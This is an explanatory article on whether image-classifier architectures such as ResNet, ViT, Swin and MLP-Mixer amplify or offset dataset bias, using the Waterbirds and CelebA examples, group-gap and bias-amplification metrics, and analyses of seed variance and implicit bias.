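# How Network Architecture Offsets or Amplifies Dataset Bias in Image Classifiers

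## Architectures, biased training sets and gaps between groups

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "waterbird" or "blond". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of computation. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that multiply each layer's input, until its outputs match the labels on a set of example images. If some kinds of image are rare in the training set, or if an irrelevant feature usually accompanies one label, the classifier tends to make more mistakes on some groups of images or people than on others, even when its average accuracy is high. The group gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group accuracy. Researchers try to shrink it by rebalancing the images or changing the training objective. The network's design might also matter, because two designs trained on the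 same images may rely on different features.

### Three ways to combine pixels

A network's architecture consists of its kinds of layer, their order and the connections between them. Designers fix the architecture before training, which sets only the weights. Image networks fall into families according to the operation they use to combine information from different places in a picture. We can illustrate the main families with a layer that turns the 36 pixel values of a 6 × 6 greyscale picture into 36 new numbers.

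A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a network made only of fully connected layers, in which every output has a separate weight for every input. A layer with 36 inputs and 36 outputs therefore has 36 × 36 = 1,296 weights. The layer has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. If the pixels of all the images are scrambled in the same way, it can learn just as well with its weights in a different order. It also has to learn to detect a vertical edge in the top left corner separately from one in the bottom right.

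A convolution replaces the 1,296 weights with a small grid of weights called the kernel, for example 3 × 3. The kernel slides over the picture, and at each position the layer multiplies the nine pixels under it by the nine weights and adds up the results. The layer uses the same nine weights at all 36 positions. *The Good, The Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (2024), a dissertation on efficient network design, contrasts convolution, which shares its features across positions, with a fully connected layer, which learns independent features for each one. A convolutional layer is local, because each output depends only on a small neighbourhood. Sharing the weights also makes it translation equivariant, so if the bird moves one pixel to the right, the layer's response does too (edges aside). Because of locality, information from one corner of the toy picture needs five 3 × 3 layers to reach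 the opposite corner. Real networks shorten this path by making the grid coarser in deeper layers.

Self-attention, the operation behind transformers, starts by cutting the picture into patches. Patches of 2 × 2 pixels give nine of them, each a list of four numbers. Three learned matrices, the same for every patch, turn each list into a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query of one patch with the keys of all nine, converts the nine scores into shares that add up to one, and replaces the patch's content with the average of the nine values weighted by those shares. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ the length of a key,

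$$\text{output} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

If queries, keys and values are also four numbers long, the three matrices hold 48 weights in total. That count excludes the 81 shares, which the layer computes for each image from what the patches contain. A patch in one corner can therefore draw on a patch in the opposite corner in the very first layer. Self-attention alone does not account for where a patch lies, as Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) point out in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*. Designers supply this information by adding to each patch a position embedding, a list of numbers specific to its place in the image.

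### Six networks

The table places six widely used networks in these families.

| Network | Family | Reach of one spatial layer | Spatial structure built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Convolution | Mostly 3 × 3 neighbourhoods | Locality, shared weights, coarser grid with depth |
| ConvNeXt | Convolution | 7 × 7 neighbourhoods | As ResNet |
| ViT, DeiT | Self-attention | All patches | The cut into patches; other spatial relations learned |
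| Swin | Self-attention | A window of 7 × 7 patches | Locality, relative position, coarser grid with depth |
| MLP-Mixer | Fully connected | All patches | The cut into patches; identical processing of each patch |

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced ResNet, whose new feature was the shortcut. A block of layers computes a correction $F(x)$, and the shortcut adds the block's input back, giving $y = F(x) + x$. This makes deep networks trainable but is unrelated to spatial structure. In *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision*, Bourceanu, De La Fuente and colleagues (2025) recount that a plain 34-layer network ended with a higher training loss than an 18-layer one, and that the deeper network did better once both had shortcuts.

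*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, ViT. With 16 × 16 patches, an image of 224 × 224 pixels becomes a sequence of 196 patches. The position embeddings carry no information about two-dimensional layout when training begins, so the network has to learn from data which patches are adjacent. The architecture allows each attention head (one of several parallel copies of the attention operation within a layer) to draw on the whole image. After training, some heads attend to most of the image even in the lowest layers, while others attend mainly to nearby patches, much as a convolution would.

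At its base size, DeiT has the same architecture as ViT, but Touvron and colleagues changed the training and used only ImageNet, a public set of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, whereas the original ViT was trained on hundreds of millions. Differences between ViT and DeiT therefore mostly reflect data and training. One variant of DeiT also learns to copy the answers of an already trained "teacher" network, and its accuracy depends on the kind of teacher. A convolutional teacher with 81.7% accuracy produced a student with 82.7%, while a transformer teacher with 81.8% produced a student with 81.9%. Touvron and colleagues think the student probably inherits some of the convolutional network's preferences. If so, a network with a transformer architecture can still get some of its behaviour from convolution.

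*Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced a transformer that, like a convolutional network, starts with local regions of the image. It confines attention to windows of 7 × 7 small patches, which cover only 28 × 28 pixels in the first layer. A patch in that layer therefore can't draw on every other patch, as it can in a standard vision transformer. The windows shift between layers so that information can cross their borders, and the network merges neighbouring patches as it deepens.

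Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) ran the reverse experiment in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, turning a ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt by redesigning it step by step along the lines of Swin, without adding attention. They first replaced the training recipe, which covers everything in training apart from architecture and data, such as the optimiser, the random distortions of the images and the length of training. That alone raised accuracy on ImageNet by 2.7 points, from 76.1% to 78.8%. The architectural changes that followed, among them larger kernels and fewer activation and normalisation layers, added another 2.6 points and brought it to 81.4%, already past the comparable Swin. A comparison between an old ResNet and a new transformer therefore reflects differences in both recipe and architecture.

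MLP-Mixer (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) usually represents the fully connected family in large comparisons, but it differs considerably from the plain MLP in the toy example. It arranges an image as a table with one row per patch and one column per feature. It applies the same small MLP to every column to mix information between patches, and a second MLP to every row to mix features within each patch. Tolstikhin and colleagues describe it as a very special kind of convolutional network whose kernels cover either a single patch or the full image.

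### Inductive bias and the other kind of bias

If every waterbird in a training set is swimming and every landbird is standing in a forest, the rules "water means waterbird" and "webbed feet mean waterbird" fit the images equally well. An inductive bias is whatever leads a classifier to prefer one rule over the other. Gordon and desJardins, in their framework for selecting such biases, quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict agreement with the examples. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, likewise stress that the preference is independent of the observed data. They rate the bias of a fully connected layer as very weak and list many sources of bias outside the architecture, including dropout (switching off random units during training), data augmentation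 and the optimiser. An architectural inductive bias is one that comes from the network's structure.

Tolstikhin and colleagues trained an MLP-Mixer and a ResNet-50 on images in which they had scrambled the order of the patches and the pixels within each patch, using the same scramble for every image. The Mixer's accuracy curve matched its curve on intact images exactly, while the ResNet's accuracy fell markedly. When they scrambled pixels across the whole image, the Mixer's accuracy fell by about 45% and the ResNet's by about 75%. The images held the same information throughout. The ResNet lost accuracy because its structure is built on the assumption that adjacent pixels belong together. The Mixer's structure is built on the same assumption about pixels within a patch, so it lost accuracy only in the second test.

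The assumptions built into convolutional networks help most when training examples are few. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained vision transformers (ViTs) and convolutional networks on random subsets of JFT-300M, a private Google collection of some 300 million labelled images. A ViT did much worse than a ResNet-50 that used a similar amount of computation when both were trained on 9 million images, but better when they were trained on 90 million or more. A rare group is in some sense a small dataset inside a large one, so architecture might also affect accuracy on rare groups. This is only a suspicion, because the experiment measured overall accuracy and did not compare groups.

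In the social sense, bias means that a system treats some people worse than others. A network's preference for local patterns is not in itself unfair to anyone, but a preference for one visual feature may lead the network to fail on people for whom that feature is misleading. Below, "architectural inductive bias" refers to the network's structure, "data-level bias" to a skew in the training set, and "group gap" to the unequal accuracy that may result.

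### How a training set can be skewed

The standard example of a skewed set is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either ocean and lake or bamboo and broadleaf forest. In the training set 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The task is to name the type of bird. The bird itself is the core cue, the one that defines the label. The background is a spurious cue, which goes along with the label in the training set without defining it. Each pairing of a label with a value of the spurious attribute makes one group, so there are four, with these counts among the 4,795 training images:

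| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

The 56 waterbirds on land and the 184 landbirds on water are conflict examples, images whose background points to the wrong label. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training set but wrong on every conflict example, so its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all groups, would be zero. To measure accuracy on the rare groups reliably, Sagawa and colleagues divided each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set.

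The skew in Waterbirds has more than one component. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate the components with Bayes' rule. They treat an image $x$ as a combination of core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and attributes $a$, and write the probability of a label $y$ as

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

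The first factor is the evidence from the bird, which is assumed to stay the same between training and use. The second is the evidence from the background, and the third is how common the label is. If a bird is so blurred that its shape reveals nothing, the first factor has no effect. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training set, and 95% of them have a water background, compared with 26% of all birds. Over water, the second factor is therefore about 3.7, and the blurred bird has an 85% probability of being a waterbird. Over land, the probability is 1.6%. Both probabilities are correct for the training distribution, so training rewards a classifier for relying on the background when the bird is hard to make out. That classifier makes mistakes when the backgrounds change.

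Yang and colleagues derive four basic kinds of skew from the formula. In a spurious correlation, an attribute is much more common with one label than its overall frequency would suggest, as water is with waterbirds. Attribute imbalance means one value of an attribute is rare, as when few photographs are taken at night or few chest X-rays come from one hospital. Class imbalance means one label is rare. In the fourth kind, an attribute absent from the training data appears when the classifier is used, such as a desert behind a bird. Real datasets combine these kinds, and by this classification Waterbirds contains the first three.

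Biased labels also belong on the list, because the formula has no term for them. If annotators overlook blond hair more often on men than on women, the training labels will be wrong more often for men, and a network that fits those labels will reproduce the annotators' error. If the same annotators also label the test set, a classifier that recognises blond hair equally well on everyone will score worse on men, and its gap between groups will look larger than it is.

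The other dataset that recurs in this field is CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, with hair colour as the label and gender, as annotated, as the spurious attribute. Its training set has 162,770 images. According to *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022), 94% of the images labelled "blond" show women; blond men number 1,387. The correlation is more lopsided than the one in Waterbirds. Only about one man in fifty has the "blond" label, so "man" strongly predicts its absence, but "woman" is a poor predictor of blond hair because only about one woman in four has the label. Dark-haired women are in fact the largest group, with 71,629 images. Studies also use CelebA for different tasks. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) uses it to predict grey hair, where men are the majority,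 so its figures are not comparable with those for blond hair.

### Standard training, pretraining and the question

Standard training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation, looks for the weights $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training images:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how far the output for an image is from its label. The formula does not include groups, and the 56 waterbirds on land carry 1.2% of the weight. A large network usually still fits these images. The ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues, trained this way, classified every training image correctly in all four groups, but its test accuracy was 60.0% on the worst group and 97.3% on average. It had fitted the rare images without learning a rule from them that worked on new ones.

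That ResNet-50 had already been trained on other images. A few thousand images are too few to train a large network from scratch, so practitioners first train it on a large general collection (pretraining) and then on the images for the task at hand (fine-tuning). To fine-tune ViT, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replace its two-layer classification head with a single linear layer that has one output for each new class and weights initially set to zero. The usual pretraining collections differ greatly in size: ImageNet has 1.3 million images, its superset ImageNet-21k has 14 million, and JFT-300M has about 300 million. Two networks fine-tuned on the 4,795 images of Waterbirds can therefore be said to learn from "the same data" even though one was pretrained on about two hundred times as many images as the other.

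The training recipe is just as easy to overlook. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped standard training after a single pass through Waterbirds, the same ResNet-50, trained on the same images, had an accuracy of 6.7% on its worst group instead of 60.0%. It is also unclear what an equal recipe would be for two different architectures. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that strong regularisation (measures that keep a network from fitting its training images too closely) was key when training ViT on ImageNet from scratch, so settings chosen for a ResNet may put a transformer at a disadvantage.

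A group gap therefore depends on at least four things: the architecture $A$, the pretraining set $P$, the fine-tuning set $D$ and the recipe $R$. Whether a change in the gap counts as amplifying or offsetting the data's bias depends further on the measure. The question about architecture concerns one difference,

$$\text{gap}(A_1,P,D,R)-\text{gap}(A_2,P,D,R),$$

where $A_1$ might be a ResNet and $A_2$ a ViT: with the data and the recipe held fixed, how much does the gap change when only the architecture does?

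## What it means to amplify or offset a dataset's bias

Which of two networks looks fairer can depend on the score. Suppose that model A classifies 96% of one group's images correctly and 80% of another's, while model B manages 88% and 76%. If $\text{acc}_g$ is the accuracy on group $g$, the two scores already introduced and a third, the error ratio, are

$$\text{group gap}=\max_g \text{acc}_g-\min_g \text{acc}_g,$$

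$$\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_g \text{acc}_g,\qquad \text{error ratio}=\frac{\max_g(1-\text{acc}_g)}{\min_g(1-\text{acc}_g)}.$$

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Group gap | 16 points | 12 points |
| Error ratio | 5 | 2 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 80% | 76% |

Model B has the smaller gap and the smaller error ratio, yet it makes more mistakes than model A on both groups. A gap can shrink because the best-served group loses accuracy, which benefits no one. The error ratio becomes very large when one group has almost no errors. A model with accuracies of 99.9% and 99.5% has the same ratio as model A, although its gap is less than half a point. Worst-group accuracy avoids both problems but reflects only one group. Some comparisons of architectures use other measures, such as Mandal and colleagues' Accuracy Difference or, in face recognition, rank disparity.

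Research on spurious correlations mostly reports worst-group accuracy. After training more than 10,000 models, Yang and colleagues concluded that it trades off against other measures, including worst-case precision. For a classifier that detects blond hair, precision is the share of its "blond" answers that are correct. According to *Mind the GAP* (2024), the CelebA test set has 180 blond men and 7,535 men who are not blond. Suppose a classifier starts answering "blond" more often for men, so that it recognises 80% of the blond men instead of 50% but mislabels 4% of the others instead of 1%. Its accuracy on blond men rises by 30 points, but its precision among men falls from 54% to 32% because non-blond men far outnumber blond men.

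That readiness depends on the decision threshold, the score above which the classifier labels an image "blond". A gap between groups can arise because the network is worse at ranking one group's positive images above its negative ones, or because it ranks both groups equally well but uses a threshold that suits only one. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) separates these causes and attributes the differences to the shared threshold. Changing the threshold can change such a gap without changing the network. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) also found that conclusions about fairness varied with the metric, the threshold and the definition of the groups.

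### Skew in the predictions and skew in the labels

None of these scores refers to the training data, but "amplify" implies a starting point. The usual one is the skew in the training labels. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied photographs with labels for an activity and for the person performing it. Women made up 66% of the people cooking in the training set and 84% of the people cooking in the model's predictions, so the model had amplified the skew by 18 points. To get an overall figure, Zhao and colleagues computed for each activity or object $o$ the share $b(o,g)$ of its images that show gender $g$, and averaged the increase over all of them:

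$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o}\;\sum_{g:\,b(o,g)>1/|G|}\big[\tilde b(o,g)-b(o,g)\big].$$

Here $b$ is the share in the training set, $\tilde b$ the share in the predictions, $|O|$ the number of activities or objects and $|G|$ the number of genders. With two genders, the inner sum includes only the gender that makes up more than half. The average increase was 5.0 points for 212 activities and 3.6 points for 66 kinds of object.

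*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) showed that this measure can have the wrong sign. The object photographs contain about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appear in 56% of the images with ovens, so the formula treats ovens as a male object, even though men's share of the images overall is higher. The trained model strengthened the link between women and ovens, and the formula counted this as a 10-point reduction in bias. The measure also mixes two kinds of error, because the model predicted both gender and objects. It may have predicted a keyboard because a man was in the picture, or a man because there was a keyboard. The result was also sensitive to the threshold. The model predicted "man" for 75.6% of people when the true share was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the threshold to correct this, measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

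Their replacement keeps the two directions apart. For an image classifier that predicts only the label, the relevant direction runs from attribute to label. Let $p(y\mid a)$ be the share of images with attribute $a$ that have label $y$, and $\hat p(y\mid a)$ the share to which the classifier assigns that label. Then

$$\text{BiasAmp}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{a,y}s_{ay}\,\big[\hat p(y\mid a)-p(y\mid a)\big],$$

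where $N$ is the number of pairs of attribute and label, and $s_{ay}$ is $+1$ if the two occur together more often than chance would produce and $-1$ if they do not. Wang and Russakovsky illustrate the idea with 40 women, 30 of whom are painting, and 40 men, 10 of whom are. A classifier that answers "painting" for 90% of the women and 10% of the men has an amplification of 0.15. One that answers it for 60% and 40% has an amplification of −0.15, so it dampens the skew.

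A bias amplification of zero means only that the predictions are as skewed as the labels. A classifier with no errors scores zero. So does one that correctly predicts "painting" for 24 of the 30 women who paint and wrongly predicts it for 6 of the 10 who do not, because its total is still 30 of the 40 women. If it makes the mirror-image mistakes on men, its accuracy is 80% on the people who fit the pattern and 40% on the conflict examples, a group gap of 40 points despite zero bias amplification.

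### When the reference points disagree

Suppose that, in the same setting, model A is 96% accurate on people who fit the pattern and 80% accurate on the conflict examples, while model B is 88% and 76% accurate. Model A then answers "painting" for 0.75 × 96% + 0.25 × 20% = 77% of the women, 2 points more than the true 75%. Model B answers "painting" for 72%. Relative to the skew in the labels, model A amplifies the bias and model B dampens it, mostly because B misses more of the women who really are painting.

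A different reference point is the same network after training on balanced data. In the notation of the previous section, the quantity of interest is

$$\text{gap}(A,P,D_{\text{skewed}},R)-\text{gap}(A,P,D_{\text{balanced}},R).$$

If model A has a gap of 13 points after balanced training and model B has a gap of 3, then the skewed data added 3 points to A's gap and 9 to B's. By this standard, the skew widens both networks' gaps, and B is more susceptible than A, even though it dampened the bias by the previous standard.

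One can also compare the two networks directly on the skewed data. B's gap is 4 points smaller than A's, so relative to A it offsets some of the bias, though its worst-group accuracy is 4 points lower. This comparison is the most useful for someone who has to choose a network and cannot change the data. However, it does not show that the skew caused the difference, because one group may be harder for A whatever the training set contains. Only the balanced runs can separate these explanations, and they double the compute the experiment needs.

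### How amplification varies within one family

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, built a task in which they could set the skew exactly. They used small public images of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and of animals and objects (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), divided the classes at random into a positive and a negative half, and trained ResNets to tell the halves apart. They inverted some of the images, as in a photographic negative, to create two groups. A positive image had a probability of $1/2-\epsilon$ of being inverted, and a negative image $1/2+\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0.3$, 20% of the positive and 80% of the negative images are inverted, so a classifier that used only inversion would be right 80% of the time. The test images had the same skew as the training images. Hall and colleagues used the directional measure and generally averaged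 results over 20 models.

Amplification was zero at $\epsilon=0$, grew with the skew over most of the range and shrank again near the maximum. It had to shrink because no classifier's amplification can exceed $1/2-\epsilon$, which falls to zero when inversion determines the label. A classifier that relies on inversion alone reaches this limit. The zero at $\epsilon=0$ doesn't show that the model's predictions were unbiased. In simulations, *DPA* (2024) found that the directional measure stays at zero for a balanced dataset however biased the predictions become.

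Hall and colleagues varied the capacity of a CIFAR-100 ResNet, meaning how complex a function it can fit. They changed its depth from 8 to 110 layers, its width from 4 to 64 channels in the first layer, and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In each case, amplification was lowest at an intermediate capacity and rose on either side. They suggest that a small network has to rely on whatever is easy to extract, here the inversion, while a very large one can extract both cues and uses the inversion to become more confident. Accuracy, however, kept rising with depth and width. A weight decay of $1.9\times10^{-4}$ gave the best accuracy, while $5.2\times10^{-4}$ gave the least amplification. Choosing a network for its average accuracy therefore may not minimize amplification.

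As Hall and colleagues shrank the training set to a tenth of its full size, amplification first rose and then fell, probably because a network that overfits a tiny set never learns the real correlation and so cannot exaggerate it. Overconfidence, the amount by which a network's confidence exceeds its accuracy, did not reliably predict amplification. As overconfidence increased, amplification rose among large networks but fell among small ones.

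During training at $\epsilon=0.3$, amplification was strongest in the early epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set). Accuracy on images that fitted the pattern rose almost at once, while accuracy on the conflict examples started very low and caught up slowly. Amplification then declined, apart from a slight increase each time the learning rate dropped. This complicates comparisons of architectures after a fixed number of epochs, because a network that learns more slowly may still be in its early, strongly biased phase.

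Hall and colleagues suspected that the early peak occurred because inversion is easier to see than the difference between classes. To test this, they swapped the roles, making inversion the class to predict and object type the group. The network then dampened the skew early in training. They also blended two CIFAR-10 images, one determining the class and the other the group, and varied the weight of each. When the group image was faint, the networks dampened the skew. Once it was more visible than the class image, amplification began to rise and became positive.

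This last result is the most relevant to architecture because, if amplification depends on which cue is easier to recognise and different operations make different cues easy, two architecture families could amplify different biases in the same dataset. Hall and colleagues did not test this, since all their networks were ResNets. Real attributes also vary in visibility far more than a simple inversion can represent. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports that, across eleven combinations of medical dataset and attribute, classifiers identified patients' groups with scores from 0.642 to 0.986, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

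### Unequal difficulty in balanced data

Balancing a dataset does not necessarily make a model equally accurate on every category. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2022) observe that some categories are harder to tell apart than others, and that the order of difficulty depends partly on the network. A ResNet-18 separated flowers from aquatic mammals almost perfectly but was much worse at separating insects from other invertebrates. When Bell and Sagun ranked pairs of CIFAR-100 categories by difficulty, the rankings of different models were always positively correlated, but sometimes only weakly. The distance between the average images of two categories, a simple property of the data, explained about 6% of the variation in difficulty.

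They then combined an easy pair and a hard pair into a single task. The network had to put aquatic mammals and medium-sized mammals into one class, and flowers and carnivores into the other. Both "groups", the easy pair and the hard pair, had the same number of images and the same mix of labels. The estimated disparity $\tilde d$ is the difference in test accuracy when a separate network learns each group, and the observed disparity $d$ is the difference when one network learns both:

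$$\tilde d=\text{acc}_{\alpha}(\text{trained on }\alpha)-\text{acc}_{\beta}(\text{trained on }\beta),$$

$$d=\text{acc}_{\alpha}(\text{trained on both})-\text{acc}_{\beta}(\text{trained on both}),\qquad k=\frac{d}{\tilde d}.$$

An amplification factor $k$ above 1 means joint training makes the gap between groups wider than expected from how hard each group is to learn on its own. Bell and Sagun attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the easiest predictive cue. Here the network learns the easy group first and does worse on the hard one.

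Because the dataset is fixed, $k$ can be compared between networks. Bell and Sagun estimated it by regression over 30 such tasks and obtained $1.19\pm0.12$ for ResNet-18 and $0.84\pm0.04$ for LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. If the ± values are standard errors, as in their chart of the same coefficients, the ResNet's factor is only about 1.6 standard errors above 1, though the difference between the two networks is clearer. LeNet is still not an obvious choice for fairness, because the simpler models had poor accuracy overall and, as Bell and Sagun note, may have been about equally bad on every group. A network with a low $k$ can also have a large gap. For example, one with $\tilde d=d=10$ points has a lower factor than one with $\tilde d=2$ and $d=4$.

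Making ResNet-18 wider reduced $k$ to almost 1. This seems to contradict the V-shaped curve of Hall and colleagues, but only one of the two experiments had a spurious cue available. Extra capacity may help with a hard group and still make it easier to exploit a shortcut. Training time had a similar effect in both experiments, with $k$ peaking at about 1.2 early on before settling slightly above 1. Weight decay barely changed $k$.

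Bell and Sagun also looked for the effect in photographs of people. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to estimate age on FairFace, a set of faces annotated by perceived race, after equalising the size and age distribution of each group. The network did worst on faces annotated as black. In all but one comparison with another group, the gap was larger than training on each group separately predicted. For faces annotated as white, the gaps were smaller than predicted. Adding images until the black-annotated group was about 1.6 times as large as the others reduced the disparity substantially. Showing the existing images of that group twice as often also helped, but less. Balanced data is therefore a less neutral reference point than it sounds, because the fairest training set for a given network may be unbalanced.

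### Small test groups

Measured gaps also contain chance. If a group has $n$ test images, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{acc}_g\,(1-\text{acc}_g)}{n}}.$$

The Waterbirds test set has 642 waterbirds on land, so an accuracy of 89% on them has a standard error of about 1.2 points. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 50% on them has a standard error of about 3.7 points. If two networks are tested on those 180 men and their errors are unrelated, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of 5.3 points and would have to exceed 10 points to be significant at the usual 95% level. A smaller difference is enough if the networks tend to fail on the same images, but researchers can check this only from the individual predictions. Validation sets, which researchers use to choose settings and checkpoints, can be even smaller. The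 Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, so the same 89% accuracy has a standard error of 2.7 points.

Chance also inflates the measured gap on average, because the group with the highest measured accuracy was probably lucky and the group with the lowest was probably unlucky. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed this upward error in simulations for all six summary measures they examined, including the gap. For example, if four groups of 180 images each all have a true accuracy of 90%, the expected measured gap is about 4.6 points. The error is largest in comparisons with many small groups.

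The usual remedy is bootstrapping, which redraws the test images many times with replacement and records how the result varies. It can fail here because redrawing adds random variation to what the test sample already has. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true accuracy and calculated 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups. In 1,000 repetitions, the ordinary intervals never contained the true variance of zero, while intervals corrected for both sources of variation contained it more than 99% of the time.

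Even uncorrected intervals are often wide enough to make a ranking uncertain. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) compares detectors of faked talking-head videos across eight combinations of gender and race, after training them on balanced data. On one measure of disparity in false alarms, Xception scored 41 (95% interval 25 to 69) and FTCN scored 64 (44 to 103), so the intervals overlap.

### Variation between training runs

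Test-set intervals describe one trained network. Retraining the same architecture with a different random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the images, produces a different network, and the gap may change much more than the average accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites an experiment in which the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 0.1 points over 50 seeds. Worst-group accuracy is less stable. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), three ResNet-50 runs on CelebA ended at 67.6%, 68.3% and 73.0%, below the minimum set for their training methods, while runs of those methods with other seeds met the minimum.

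Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, looked for the source of this variation. They trained a small network 50 times on census data and on CelebA, where the task was to recognise smiling and the inputs were features from a pretrained ResNet-50. They measured fairness by average odds, the mean of the differences between groups in true and false positive rates. Average odds varied widely between runs, while a measure of overall performance hardly changed. Most of the variation came from the order of the training images. On CelebA, the correlation between runs' fairness scores across epochs was 0.92 when the runs shared the same order but had different initial weights, and 0.01 when they shared the same initial weights but had different orders.

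The rare groups explain the spread in scores. On the census data, the share of examples whose predictions changed late in training was almost twice as large in the smallest group, women with high incomes, as in any other group. The most recent batches had the greatest influence, so Ganesh and colleagues could shift accuracy from one group to another by reordering the data for one final epoch. As a result, scores across the late epochs of a single run had nearly the same distribution as scores across 200 runs, so estimating the spread takes little compute. However, the networks were small and worked mostly from ready-made features or tables, so the result may not carry over unchanged to fine-tuning a whole vision transformer.

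If the standard deviation between seeds is $\sigma$, two single runs have to differ by about $1.96\sqrt2\,\sigma\approx2.77\,\sigma$ before seed variation becomes an unlikely explanation. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) applied this rule to speech models. In one setting, the standard deviation of a normalised gap between ethnic groups was 0.108, which gave a threshold of 0.30. For one measure of differences between accents, the calculation required 94 seeds per configuration, more than anyone will train in practice. The standard deviation came from only six runs and changed by more than a factor of two with the amount of training data, so a threshold from one experiment is not safe to use in another.

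Fairness does not always vary widely between seeds. *FairReL* (2026), a study of face-forgery detection, reports standard deviations of at most 0.6 points for its fairness measures, although three seeds are few for estimating a spread. When equally accurate networks differ in fairness, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, recommend deliberately searching for the fairer ones. This variation complicates comparisons of architectures, because someone who trains ten architectures once each and keeps the fairest has also searched through ten seeds, and may credit the architecture for a result that was due to luck.

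In a small test, Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned three convolutional networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18, on CelebA five times each, with "big nose" and "young" as the labels and gender as the attribute. The networks ranked consistently by average precision, a measure of overall performance. However, their 95% intervals for bias amplification and for the difference in false positive rates overlapped, so the experiment didn't show that any of the three was fairer. Changing the ratio of majority to minority images in the training set did change amplification, by much more than random variation.

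## How an architecture steers learning toward one cue

When several rules fit the training images equally well, which one a network learns depends on its architecture and on the procedure that adjusts its weights. The usual procedure is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) note in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* that coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, leads even a one-layer classifier to a different solution. In their own theorems, they keep gradient descent and change only the architecture.

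### Two ways to build the same rules

The theorems concern linear networks, which lack the activation functions that real networks apply between layers (for example, replacing every negative number with zero). Whatever its depth, a linear network with one output computes a weighted sum of the pixels,

$$f(x)=\langle\beta,x\rangle=\sum_p\beta_p x_p,$$

and the sign of the sum is its answer, +1 or −1. The list of pixel weights $\beta$ is the rule that the network has learned. A fully connected linear network and a convolutional one can both produce every possible $\beta$. They differ only in how the weights in their layers combine to produce it.

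The margin of an image is its label times the output, $y\langle\beta,x\rangle$, and is positive when the answer is right. Once a rule classifies every training image correctly, doubling $\beta$ lowers the loss further. Training therefore makes $\beta$ grow without end, and only its direction affects the answers. Gunasekar and colleagues proved which direction it approaches. In a fully connected network of any depth, it is the direction of the solution to

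$$\min_\beta\|\beta\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\langle\beta,x_i\rangle\ge 1\ \text{for every training image } i.$$

In a two-layer convolutional network whose filter is as wide as the image, it is the direction of the solution to

$$\min_\beta\|\hat\beta\|_1\quad\text{subject to the same condition.}$$

The L2 norm $\|\beta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel weights. The Fourier transform $\hat\beta$ rewrites the rule as a sum of waves, from uniform brightness (frequency zero) to the finest alternation of light and dark. The L1 norm $\|\hat\beta\|_1$ is the sum of these waves' strengths, and it tends to be small when a rule consists of only a few waves.

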